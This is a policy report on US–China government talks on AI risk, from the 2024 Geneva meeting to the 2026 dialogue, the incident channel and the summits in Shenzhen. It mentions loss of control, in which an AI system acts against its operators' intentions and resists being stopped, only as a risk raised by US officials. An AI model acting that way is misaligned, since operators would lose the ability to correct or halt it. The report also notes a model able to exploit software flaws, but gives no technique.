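# The resumption of US–China government talks on artificial intelligence in 2026

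## The first government talks on AI and why they stopped

The governments of the United States and China are making their second attempt at official talks about the risks of artificial intelligence. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks, and officials held the first round in September. Later that month, the two presidents agreed on a direct line for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. The first attempt, under President Joe Biden, was a one-day meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and no further round followed for more than two years. Supporters and sceptics of the new talks both cite what happened in Geneva to make their case.

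These two governments matter most because companies in their countries dominate the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. American firms such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lead, and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek follow. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, calls the two countries the world's only AI superpowers. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that they should talk because someone can misuse a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen to do catastrophic harm anywhere. If he is right, neither government can remove the danger by regulating only its own companies.

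An intergovernmental dialogue, which diplomats also call Track I, is a formal meeting of serving officials who speak for their governments. R. David Edelman, a former US official, writes in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that "intergovernmental" generally means that companies and civil society are not invited. This is a limitation for talks on AI, because private firms develop the technology and know the most about it.

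Track II is the unofficial counterpart, in which academics, former officials and other experts meet without authority to commit anyone. If serving officials sit in, it becomes Track 1.5. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs (CPIFA) runs another. According to its *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2024), the American co-chairs that August were Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. Participants can try out ideas that their governments remain free to disown, and act out scenarios that serving officials hardly could with each other. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) includes a former American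 official's description of one exercise, in which a weapon from one imaginary country kills a pilot from another and the first country insists that its algorithm erred. The players quickly saw that nobody would believe this explanation.

After a Track I meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout, which the other side need not have approved. Most of what outsiders know about these talks comes from readouts, and the two governments' versions are best read together. A point that appears in both is probably accurate, while a point that appears in only one at least shows what that government wanted people to hear.

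Export controls, the subject that divided the Geneva meeting, are US rules that forbid the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China or require a licence for it. American officials defend them on military grounds. The restricted goods include high-end semiconductors that could help China's armed forces, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-US talks in Bangkok yield 'useful' discussions on Taiwan, other issues*. Developers need many such chips to train a frontier model, so the controls also hold back Chinese AI companies, and Chinese officials regard that as the purpose of the rules.

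### From Woodside to Geneva

The Americans wanted the talks first. Julian Gewirtz, who handled China at Biden's National Security Council (NSC), recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese officials were initially unreceptive. They were unhappy about export controls and saw the proposal as part of an intensifying competition. Gewirtz said they came round once they noticed that the rest of the world expected the two strongest AI powers to show some leadership and that agreeing had little downside for them. Unofficial talks may have helped too. An anonymous participant in these "Track II" talks told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have reached the leaders' agenda without years of such meetings, though participants have an interest in believing that their work mattered.

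Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, south of San Francisco. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, in which the leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced systems and improve AI safety through talks between their governments. Biden told reporters that afternoon that experts from both countries would get together on risk and safety and work out "what's dangerous and what's acceptable", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in a Press Conference* (2023).

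Both presidents had agreed to talk about AI, but only Biden had said publicly that the talks would be about its dangers, a difference that later mattered. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists government talks on AI among areas for dialogue and cooperation, next to counternarcotics, and does not mention "risk" or "safety" in connection with them. It also records Xi's complaint that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's interests, and his request that Biden lift the sanctions. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023) noticed the vaguer Chinese wording at the time, and noted that nobody had made clear what form the discussions would take or what they would cover.

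Five months passed before Secretary of State Antony Blinken and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, agreed in Beijing to hold the first meeting, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's Reuters report, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. In a briefing shortly before the meeting, American officials tried to lower expectations. They told reporters that they sought no joint statement or particular deliverables, would not discuss technical collaboration, and regarded US technology protection policies, which include export controls, as "not up for negotiation" (Breaking Defense, *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'*, 2024). One official said the scope of the talks was "risk and safety", with an emphasis on advanced systems (Nextgov, *US, China to meet on AI risks*, 2024).

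The Chinese foreign ministry announced a broader agenda. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) lists the technological risks of AI, global governance, and "other issues of respective concern", in that order, and reports that the two sides agreed on the list. The third item was broad enough to include chips. The differences between the two announcements were visible on 13 May and hinted at how the talks would go the next day.

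### Seven hours in a hotel

The Japan Times (2024) reported that the delegations, with roughly nine officials each, talked for seven hours at a Geneva hotel. Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led a US group from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls. Their Chinese co-chair was Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to the ministry's readout, translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

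The Americans came to discuss the extreme risks of advanced AI, including loss of control, where a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) reports that the US side also raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", but gives no examples. Before the talks, an official told Martina and Hunnicutt that China's rapid use of AI in civilian, military and national security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

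The Chinese delegates stated their "solemn position" on US "restrictions and repression" in AI, according to the official English wording in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). They also argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide. The White House statement mentions building global consensus but not the UN.

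Both governments' readouts called the exchange constructive, but in the Los Angeles Times's *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who were there say the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. Singer says the Americans brought technical experts for a detailed discussion of the worst things AI might do, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted relief from the controls. Rush Doshi, another former Biden official, similarly says in The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* that Beijing sent its foreign ministry where a technical agency could have done more.

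Diplomats from the department that manages relations with America led China's delegation. Both governments' readouts show that it also included officials from the Ministry of Science and Technology, the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the state planning commission. *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a later commentary in the newsletter Geopolitechs, interprets the diplomats' leading role as a sign that Chinese leaders valued the dialogue mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as they had once used climate talks. The Americans, led by the National Security Council, wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

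Sullivan gave the Los Angeles Times two reasons why the Chinese side showed so little interest in the American agenda. First, Chinese officials tend to see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. Second, they were less persuaded than many people in American AI that artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any intellectual task a human can, will arrive and transform everything. A conversation about systems escaping control therefore seemed to them abstract and rather remote from the factory and consumer uses they were promoting at home. Sullivan thinks Xi and Wang sincerely accepted the need for some cooperation but felt much less urgency about it.

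Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts the second reason. He told the same newspaper that Chinese technologists follow American work closely, and that China is behind the frontier because it is short of computing power, whatever its officials say about strategy. On this view, claims of indifference to the risks also deserve some doubt.

In *From Geneva*, Ryan Hass of Brookings calls the Biden-era attempt "shambolic" and says that the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and the result because nobody had done the diplomatic groundwork. The rival announcements of 13 May support his account. The harder obstacle was that American officials had ruled out in advance any negotiation on the subject their counterparts most wanted to raise, and, as Singer notes, the United States rejected the idea of trading chips for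 safety commitments. Better groundwork could have made this clear to both sides before they flew to Switzerland, but it would not have made the Chinese delegation content with it.

### What came of it

The Geneva meeting produced no agreement, and neither government's readout mentioned a joint statement, a joint project or a date for another meeting. The White House affirmed the need to keep lines of communication open on AI risk. The Chinese foreign ministry reported that both sides recognised opportunities as well as risks in AI and reaffirmed what their presidents had agreed near San Francisco, which was the basis for the talks. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, calls the results of the whole effort modest. Even Sullivan, who had good reason to defend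 the session, concedes that it brought no significant results. He maintains that it identified areas of risk for further work, but neither government's readout names them.

The Americans had promised an exchange of views and got one, so it would be a little unfair to call the talks a failure by their standard. But a first exchange of views is useful mainly if a second follows.

For a while it looked as if a second round of talks would take place. Sullivan travelled to Beijing in August 2024 to see Wang Yi, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) records an agreement to hold a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) mentions progress and next steps on AI safety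 and risk, but not a second round. That only the Chinese account mentions another round is hard to reconcile with the picture of a reluctant China and an eager America, although "an appropriate time" was too vague to commit either government to a meeting.

Neither government seems to have explained publicly why the round never took place. Timing was probably part of the reason. Americans elected Trump ten weeks after Sullivan's trip, and Biden met Xi only once more, in Lima that November, where the two affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Analysts at RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned within days of the Geneva meeting that a new Trump administration might suspend the talks.

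Sullivan says that he urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they were not particularly interested because they took a far more hands-off view of AI. Gewirtz says that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials mocked the idea of AI safety, which ruled out a dialogue about it: "the United States didn't even want it". Both men served Biden and may be inclined to fault their successors, but Geopolitechs also describes Washington as lukewarm in this period, with the two governments bargaining mainly over chips and computing power. The evidence therefore suggests that American indifference was the main reason for the silence in 2025 and early 2026, though the reason for it in the last months of 2024 remains unclear.

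The AI talks ended more quietly than many such dialogues. One administration ran out of time and the next did not pursue them, but no crisis forced them to stop. By contrast, Jay Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China suspended a series of military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022.

The unofficial talks continued. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, cites a count by the organisation Concordia AI of 12 Track II dialogues on AI safety between China and Western countries. Participants could identify dangers and compare ideas, but they could not make promises for a state, and Sullivan argued in January 2026 that such talks could not replace direct contact between governments. In early May, Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* still described Geneva as the only official round.

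By then Anthropic had begun briefing officials on Mythos, a new model able to find and exploit weaknesses in the software of banks, hospitals and governments. According to Gewirtz, the administration accepted because of Mythos that a working system posed dangers it had dismissed as conjecture. American officials began discussing an emergency channel with China in the weeks before Trump flew to Beijing.

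## What was agreed and what took place, May to December 2026

On 7 May, a week before Trump reached Beijing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official discussions of AI. It named Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and Liao Min, a Chinese vice finance minister, as the officials involved. Over the next seven months Trump and Xi met three times, and AI came up each time. Their officials held one session that China's government has publicly called a dialogue on AI. Another was due in November, but it is unclear whether it took place.

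| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May | The Wall Street Journal reports that the two governments are considering official AI talks |
| 13–15 May | Trump visits Beijing, where he and Xi discuss AI |
| 19 May | China's foreign ministry says the leaders agreed to hold a dialogue between governments |
| 21 July | Reuters reports plans for a first round in September |
| 20 September | Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discuss AI during trade talks in New York |
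| 24 September | China's commerce ministry describes the New York exchange as a first dialogue on AI |
| 25–26 September | Both governments publish the results of Xi's state visit, including an incident channel and a further exchange by or in November |
| 10 November | Secretary of State Marco Rubio says there is nothing to announce |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet for an hour in Shenzhen |
| Mid-December | Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami |

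### Mythos and the timing of the talks

Gewirtz credits Anthropic's Mythos model with turning the Trump administration towards talks. He had left government by then, but other evidence supports his account. On the eve of the Beijing summit, an essay from the Carnegie Endowment cited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as reasons to talk. The two models had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon do the same. Bessent, who would lead the talks for the United States, was already worried about the kind of attack that Mythos made easier. The essay noted that he had publicly warned of large-scale AI-assisted attacks on American banks and had urged the financial industry to prepare.

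The alarm lasted into the summer. By July, the administration had pressed Anthropic to disable worldwide access to two later models, Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials were planning the first round of the dialogue at about the same time.

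All this explains why the United States changed its mind better than it explains why China was willing to talk. In August 2024, long before Mythos was known, the Chinese government had announced an agreement to hold a second round. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand in AI, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. The partnerships do not explain the American interest well, since Trump and Xi had agreed on a dialogue two months before the conference.

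Despite fear of Mythos, the two governments did not hold the first round of talks until four months after the Beijing summit. The passages on AI that they published in September mention neither Mythos nor any other model. Mythos probably made talks acceptable in Washington. Its influence on what officials then discussed is harder to trace, though it probably contributed to the incident channel, the direct line for reporting serious AI incidents.

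### The agreement in Beijing

Trump and Xi met on 14 and 15 May and spent less time on AI than many people had expected. Trump's comments to reporters aboard Air Force One afterwards suggested that the two sides had discussed little about AI beyond cooperating on shared safety standards, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls, even though Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had joined the delegation at the last minute. If Greer's account is right, the presidents avoided the subject that had divided their officials in Geneva.

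The summit's official papers contain little about AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May presented the meeting as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry. *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), by the Washington consultancy The Asia Group, compares the two governments' accounts. Its list of topics includes aircraft, farm goods, rare earths, Taiwan, Iran and North Korea, but not AI. A Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima (2026) found that the White House had portrayed the day as a businesslike reset of trade, while Beijing had portrayed it as the start of several years of "strategic stability". An agreement to discuss dangerous software did not obviously fit either account.

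China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May, four days after Trump left, in reply to a journalist's question at a daily briefing. Guo Jiakun, a ministry spokesman, said the two leaders had had constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Malay Mail (2026) gave the wording as "launch an intergovernmental dialogue" and reported that Guo was confirming earlier remarks by Bessent. CSIS noted around that time, however, that the United States had issued no statement similar to China's. Guo said the two countries were leading AI powers and needed to work together on both developing and governing the technology. He gave no date and named no officials to lead the talks.

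Neither English version of Guo's answer uses the word "resume" or refers to the Geneva meeting. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue, and the contacts that the Wall Street Journal had reported were preparation for one. China's commerce ministry dates the first dialogue to September. The talks have resumed in the sense that officials of the two governments are formally discussing AI again after a gap of more than two years. Officially, however, the dialogue is new, and neither government has presented it as a second round of the Geneva process.

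### A first round inside the trade talks

On 21 July Reuters, citing several people, reported that officials would hold AI talks in September, before Xi's visit to Washington on the 24th. Four of them said Bessent would lead for the United States. The Washington Examiner, summarising the Reuters story, noted that this would be the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump and that neither the White House nor the Treasury had answered its questions. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Reuters that a first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem. He thought officials would try to agree on some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

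The meeting took place on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent and Greer met He Lifeng, the vice-premier in charge of China's economic and trade relations with the United States, for talks they expected to last all day, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury's Bessent and China's He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). China's commerce ministry had announced that the vice-premier's trip was for economic and trade consultations. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the talks had been successful and had focused on trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

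Four days later, at a regular press conference on 24 September, the commerce ministry's spokesman said that the two sides had held "their first dialogue on AI" during the eighth round of their trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) has the English text. The statement's fairly detailed trade section covers tariff cuts, the new trade and investment boards, and the extension of an earlier arrangement reached in Kuala Lumpur. Only one sentence concerns AI, and it does not reveal what the two sides discussed.

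The ministry used "first" to mean the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, the regular series of meetings in which the two governments bargain over tariffs. Officials had already met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, but that meeting was separate from the trade talks.

Wallstreetcn's *China and the US held their first dialogue on artificial intelligence* carries a fuller Chinese text of the briefing, which describes He Lifeng and Bessent as the two sides' leads. Both men already led the trade negotiations, so the description could refer to that role or to a new one in charge of AI. No one else had a comparable public role in the talks during these months. The ministry's account of the AI exchange does not mention Liao Min, whom the Wall Street Journal had named in May.

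These delegation heads were far more senior than those in Geneva. A vice-premier and a Treasury secretary can take a proposal straight to their presidents. But neither is an AI specialist, and they discussed AI on a day that also covered tariffs and two new boards, whereas the Geneva meeting was only about AI. Neither government seems to have said how much of the day went to AI or whether technical experts attended. Discussing AI alongside trade was also something the American officials in Geneva had tried to avoid.

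The incident channel is the only subject that a source links to the New York talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on creating it during the weekend's meetings. There is no sign that officials agreed on the definition of a frontier model, which Triolo had suggested as a modest first goal.

### Two versions of the September agreement

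Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the evening of the 25th, the White House posted its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short bulletin on the AI agreement, followed about six hours later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs then published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh.

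Unlike in May, both governments put the dialogue in writing. The American wording below is from the fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

| Point | White House | China's foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | Super intelligence, or SI | Artificial intelligence, or AI |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
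| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | The countries agreed to establish one | The countries agreed to establish one |
| Use of the term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to it | No mention |

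The two passages have the same three sentences in the same order and are almost identical apart from the names. Officials very probably negotiated a common text, and each side then substituted its own term. Unlike the two governments' accounts of Geneva, these texts give the talks the same purpose. That purpose includes benefits as well as risks, which is closer to the earlier Chinese position than to the American one.

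Neither text names the people in charge or sets out an agenda, and neither mentions chips or military AI. After its eight numbered points, the Chinese list adds that the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but it states no link between this and AI. The documents differ more on other matters than on AI, where both governments were willing to show agreement publicly. The White House reported that China planned to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of the next two years and that work on rare earth shortages was continuing, but China's list includes neither.

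The White House had promised an exchange no later than November, and China's foreign ministry had promised one in November, so a meeting in October would have met only the American commitment. Both texts also call it the "next" exchange, although they announce the dialogue as something new. This is most likely because both governments counted the New York session as the first exchange, and the presidents then named talks that their officials had already begun.

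### Super intelligence or artificial intelligence

The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". According to The Korea Times, Trump had been promoting the new term because he thought "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability, but in these documents the administration uses the term to mean AI. An "SI incident" in the American fact sheet is therefore the same thing as an "AI incident" in the Chinese list.

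The Chinese government has not adopted the term in its published accounts. The foreign ministry's list, Xinhua's bulletin and the later Chinese readout of the Shenzhen meeting all refer to AI. Phoenix Television (2026), a Hong Kong broadcaster, reported in Chinese on a November speech by Bessent, putting his "super intelligence" in quotation marks and using the ordinary Chinese word for artificial intelligence elsewhere. Only the American side has said that Xi agreed to use Trump's term, and his government's usage suggests otherwise. Xi may have said something agreeable about the term in private, or may only have raised no objection to it.

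Each side evidently knows what the other means, so this matters less for the talks than it might seem. It is still a reason for caution about American accounts of what Xi has accepted, because the White House reported an agreement and Chinese officials then wrote as though they had never made it.

### Expectations before Shenzhen

Two members of Trump's cabinet described the state of the dialogue on 10 November, and Bessent was the more hopeful. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, he said that the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them subject to human judgement, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Phoenix Television took him to mean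 that American officials would consult their Chinese counterparts on the subject during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen.

Marco Rubio was more guarded when reporters asked him, after a meeting of G7 ministers that day, whether the two governments had held serious discussions of AI guardrails since the presidents last met. He said he knew of conversations "at a technical level", but "we don't have anything to announce on it". Each side had heard the other's perspective, he said, and it was "still a work in progress". His remarks are in Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

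The two statements are compatible, because Bessent was describing what he hoped Shenzhen would produce and Rubio was describing what had happened so far. Rubio's answer is also the best public evidence of contact between September and Shenzhen, because he was asked about that period. But he did not say who had spoken to whom, or when, and he may have been thinking partly of the September talks. A week later, on 17 November, the round had not yet taken place, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and the governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel.

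The US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on chips for China on 16 November, days before the summit, which made it an awkward time to discuss technology.

### The leaders' hour in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November on the sidelines of the APEC summit. They talked for an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which Ng reports he had done for no other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The Chinese readout included a passage on AI, but its tone was less warm than the welcome.

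Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries "should" strengthen communication and coordination, guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The readout says the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for stable relations, but it does not describe anything on AI as agreed. It does not mention the dialogue, the incident channel or the armed forces.

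The next day, Bessent gave a different account, telling the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. He counted this among the trip's main achievements (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi's words about human control are broad enough to cover military AI, but they do not confirm an agreement on it.

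Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but had not gone into a definition, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance. The article also reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. That would be a larger step than anything in the September documents, but an unsourced line from an aggregator is weak evidence on its own, and neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's CNBC account contains the phrase.

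The two governments' accounts of the three summits did not always match. In May, China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan for a dialogue, but the White House put nothing comparable in writing. In September, the governments published nearly the same text. In November, their accounts differed again, and this time the American official claimed more than the Chinese readout supports.

### Whether the November round took place

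As of 6 December, there appears to be no published account of a separate session of the dialogue in November, with delegations from the two governments meeting to discuss AI as they had in New York. Neither government mentions one in its known statements about Shenzhen.

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that a working group on agriculture would soon follow, as Ng reports. The ministry had also announced the September dialogue on AI within four days. It was evidently willing to publicise such meetings, so its silence about another round on AI suggests that none took place. Still, officials could have met quietly in Shenzhen, or held a session late in the month that attracted little coverage.

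Alternatively, the governments may have regarded the presidents' meeting as the promised exchange. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the date referred to their expected meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent linked the dialogue to the same meeting in a November speech. This is probably the simplest explanation, and it would allow both governments to say that they had kept to the timetable. But it would leave very little time for AI, because the hour in Shenzhen also had to cover trade, Taiwan, drugs and Iran. The presidents could have approved a programme of work in that time, but they could hardly have compared ways of testing a frontier model.

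The technical conversations that Rubio mentioned might have met the American deadline too, because the White House had promised only an exchange "by" November, but nobody has said publicly that they counted. New York remains the only round of the new dialogue clearly on record.

### Plans for Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade will probably take up much of their time. They still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide the future of a tariff truce that expires on 10 January 2027. AsiaOne reports that Bessent told CNBC he was approaching the meeting with "a very realistic point of view".

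AI's place on the agenda is less certain. Rubio said in November that he expected the subject to come up at the G20, but China would be one of many governments there, whereas Trump and Xi set up a dialogue between their two governments. The September documents give no date for an exchange after November, and there is no sign that either government has since announced one, in Miami or later.

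## What Washington and Beijing each want from the talks

In September the two governments agreed on a broad purpose for the talks, which was to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI. Officials on each side have separately been more specific. Trump and Bessent want help keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, but they oppose anything that might make the United States lose its lead. Chinese officials want the United States to deal with China as an equal and to discuss development as well as risk. They also object to American limits on China's access to technology.

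### The American case for talking while ahead

Bessent made the American case first, in an interview CNBC broadcast during the Beijing summit in May. He said the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state actors" from obtaining the most powerful models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that officials feared criminals or terrorists would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the global financial system. The Treasury was already working with the 11 largest American banks to repair the kind of weaknesses Mythos had exposed. Bessent expected similar leaps in ability from Google and OpenAI.

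A Treasury secretary would naturally worry about banks, but focusing on this threat is also diplomatically useful, because a promise to keep a model away from a criminal gang doesn't constrain either country's armed forces. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis by three researchers in Shanghai, similarly argues that Bessent was moving the dialogue away from military and intelligence rivalry and towards a threat that both sides could acknowledge.

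In the same interview, Bessent explained why he thought China would take part. He said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and he doubted there would be any discussions if China were ahead. He therefore called keeping the lead "of utmost importance". He described the Chinese as "substantially behind us" but acknowledged that they had a very advanced AI industry. The lead would also let the United States shape the protocol, and he spoke of putting "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into it and then rolling them out to the world.

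On this reasoning, the race and the talks help each other. Chinese officials negotiate because American companies have built something China does not yet have, and they will keep negotiating as long as that remains true. If the United States slowed down, it would lose both the race and its influence over the rules.

Bessent took a similar line before and after the summit. In April he welcomed Mythos as a step that would keep America ahead of China, according to the Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. In late June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article republished by Senator Jim Banks's office. Talks with China cannot reduce that risk, because the Chinese government regards getting ahead as a success.

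Bessent's speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November was more diplomatic, perhaps because China's ambassador was in the room. He said the United States had begun the dialogue at Trump's direction to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding "between our two systems". Two means to this were the exchange of testing practices, which he hoped Shenzhen would advance, and the incident channel. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the Treasury's text of the speech, in which he described the broader aim as reducing American dependence on China without cutting the two economies apart.

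Bessent talked of exporting American practices in May but of exchanging them in November. The later wording is easier for a Chinese official to accept, though it may reflect his audience more than any change of policy. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, whose interests would not always coincide. As AI advanced, he said, they would have to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", according to The Straits Times.

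He did not say how, but the list of activities gives a fair idea. Officials can compare tests and warn each other of accidents without telling any company to build less or slow down. The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* notes that Bessent made no commitment to limit the pace of the technology. The administration thus reconciles the talks with the race mainly by keeping the talks to subjects that do not affect the race.

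### Trump on guardrails

Trump's own remarks over the autumn were less consistent. On 13 September, a week before the New York round, he acknowledged a need for some regulation, without giving specifics, but said he worried about giving up America's edge. He argued that winning the competition would itself help deal with the risks, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The next day he dismissed calls for guardrails and said that all the United States needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", as CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reports. When he agreed with Xi later that month to create the incident channel, he again said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

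By November Trump sounded more relaxed. In an interview broadcast on 8 November, CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him whether the country should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. He replied that the dangers were manageable, that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, and that "I don't mind guardrails". He still objected to rules that might leave Americans in "a deep second position" because, he said, China imposed none. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) describes this as a partial softening by a president who had preferred to let technology companies police themselves, and adds that it was unclear what level of safeguards he would accept.

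Eleven days later, Trump told the APEC leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed very careful management. Reporters disagreed about one word in his next remark. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, and IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, both quote him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, heard "globalist" instead of "robust", as did the reporter for Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish-language *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026).

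If Trump said "robust", he was ruling out all strong rules, including any that might come from talks with China, and he came close to contradicting his remarks to CBS. If he said "globalist", he was rejecting rules made by international bodies, which works against China's hopes for the United Nations but would still allow American laws and a deal between the two governments. "Globalist" fits better with what he had said earlier in the month, but the reports are too evenly split to establish which word he used.

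### Problems with the American position

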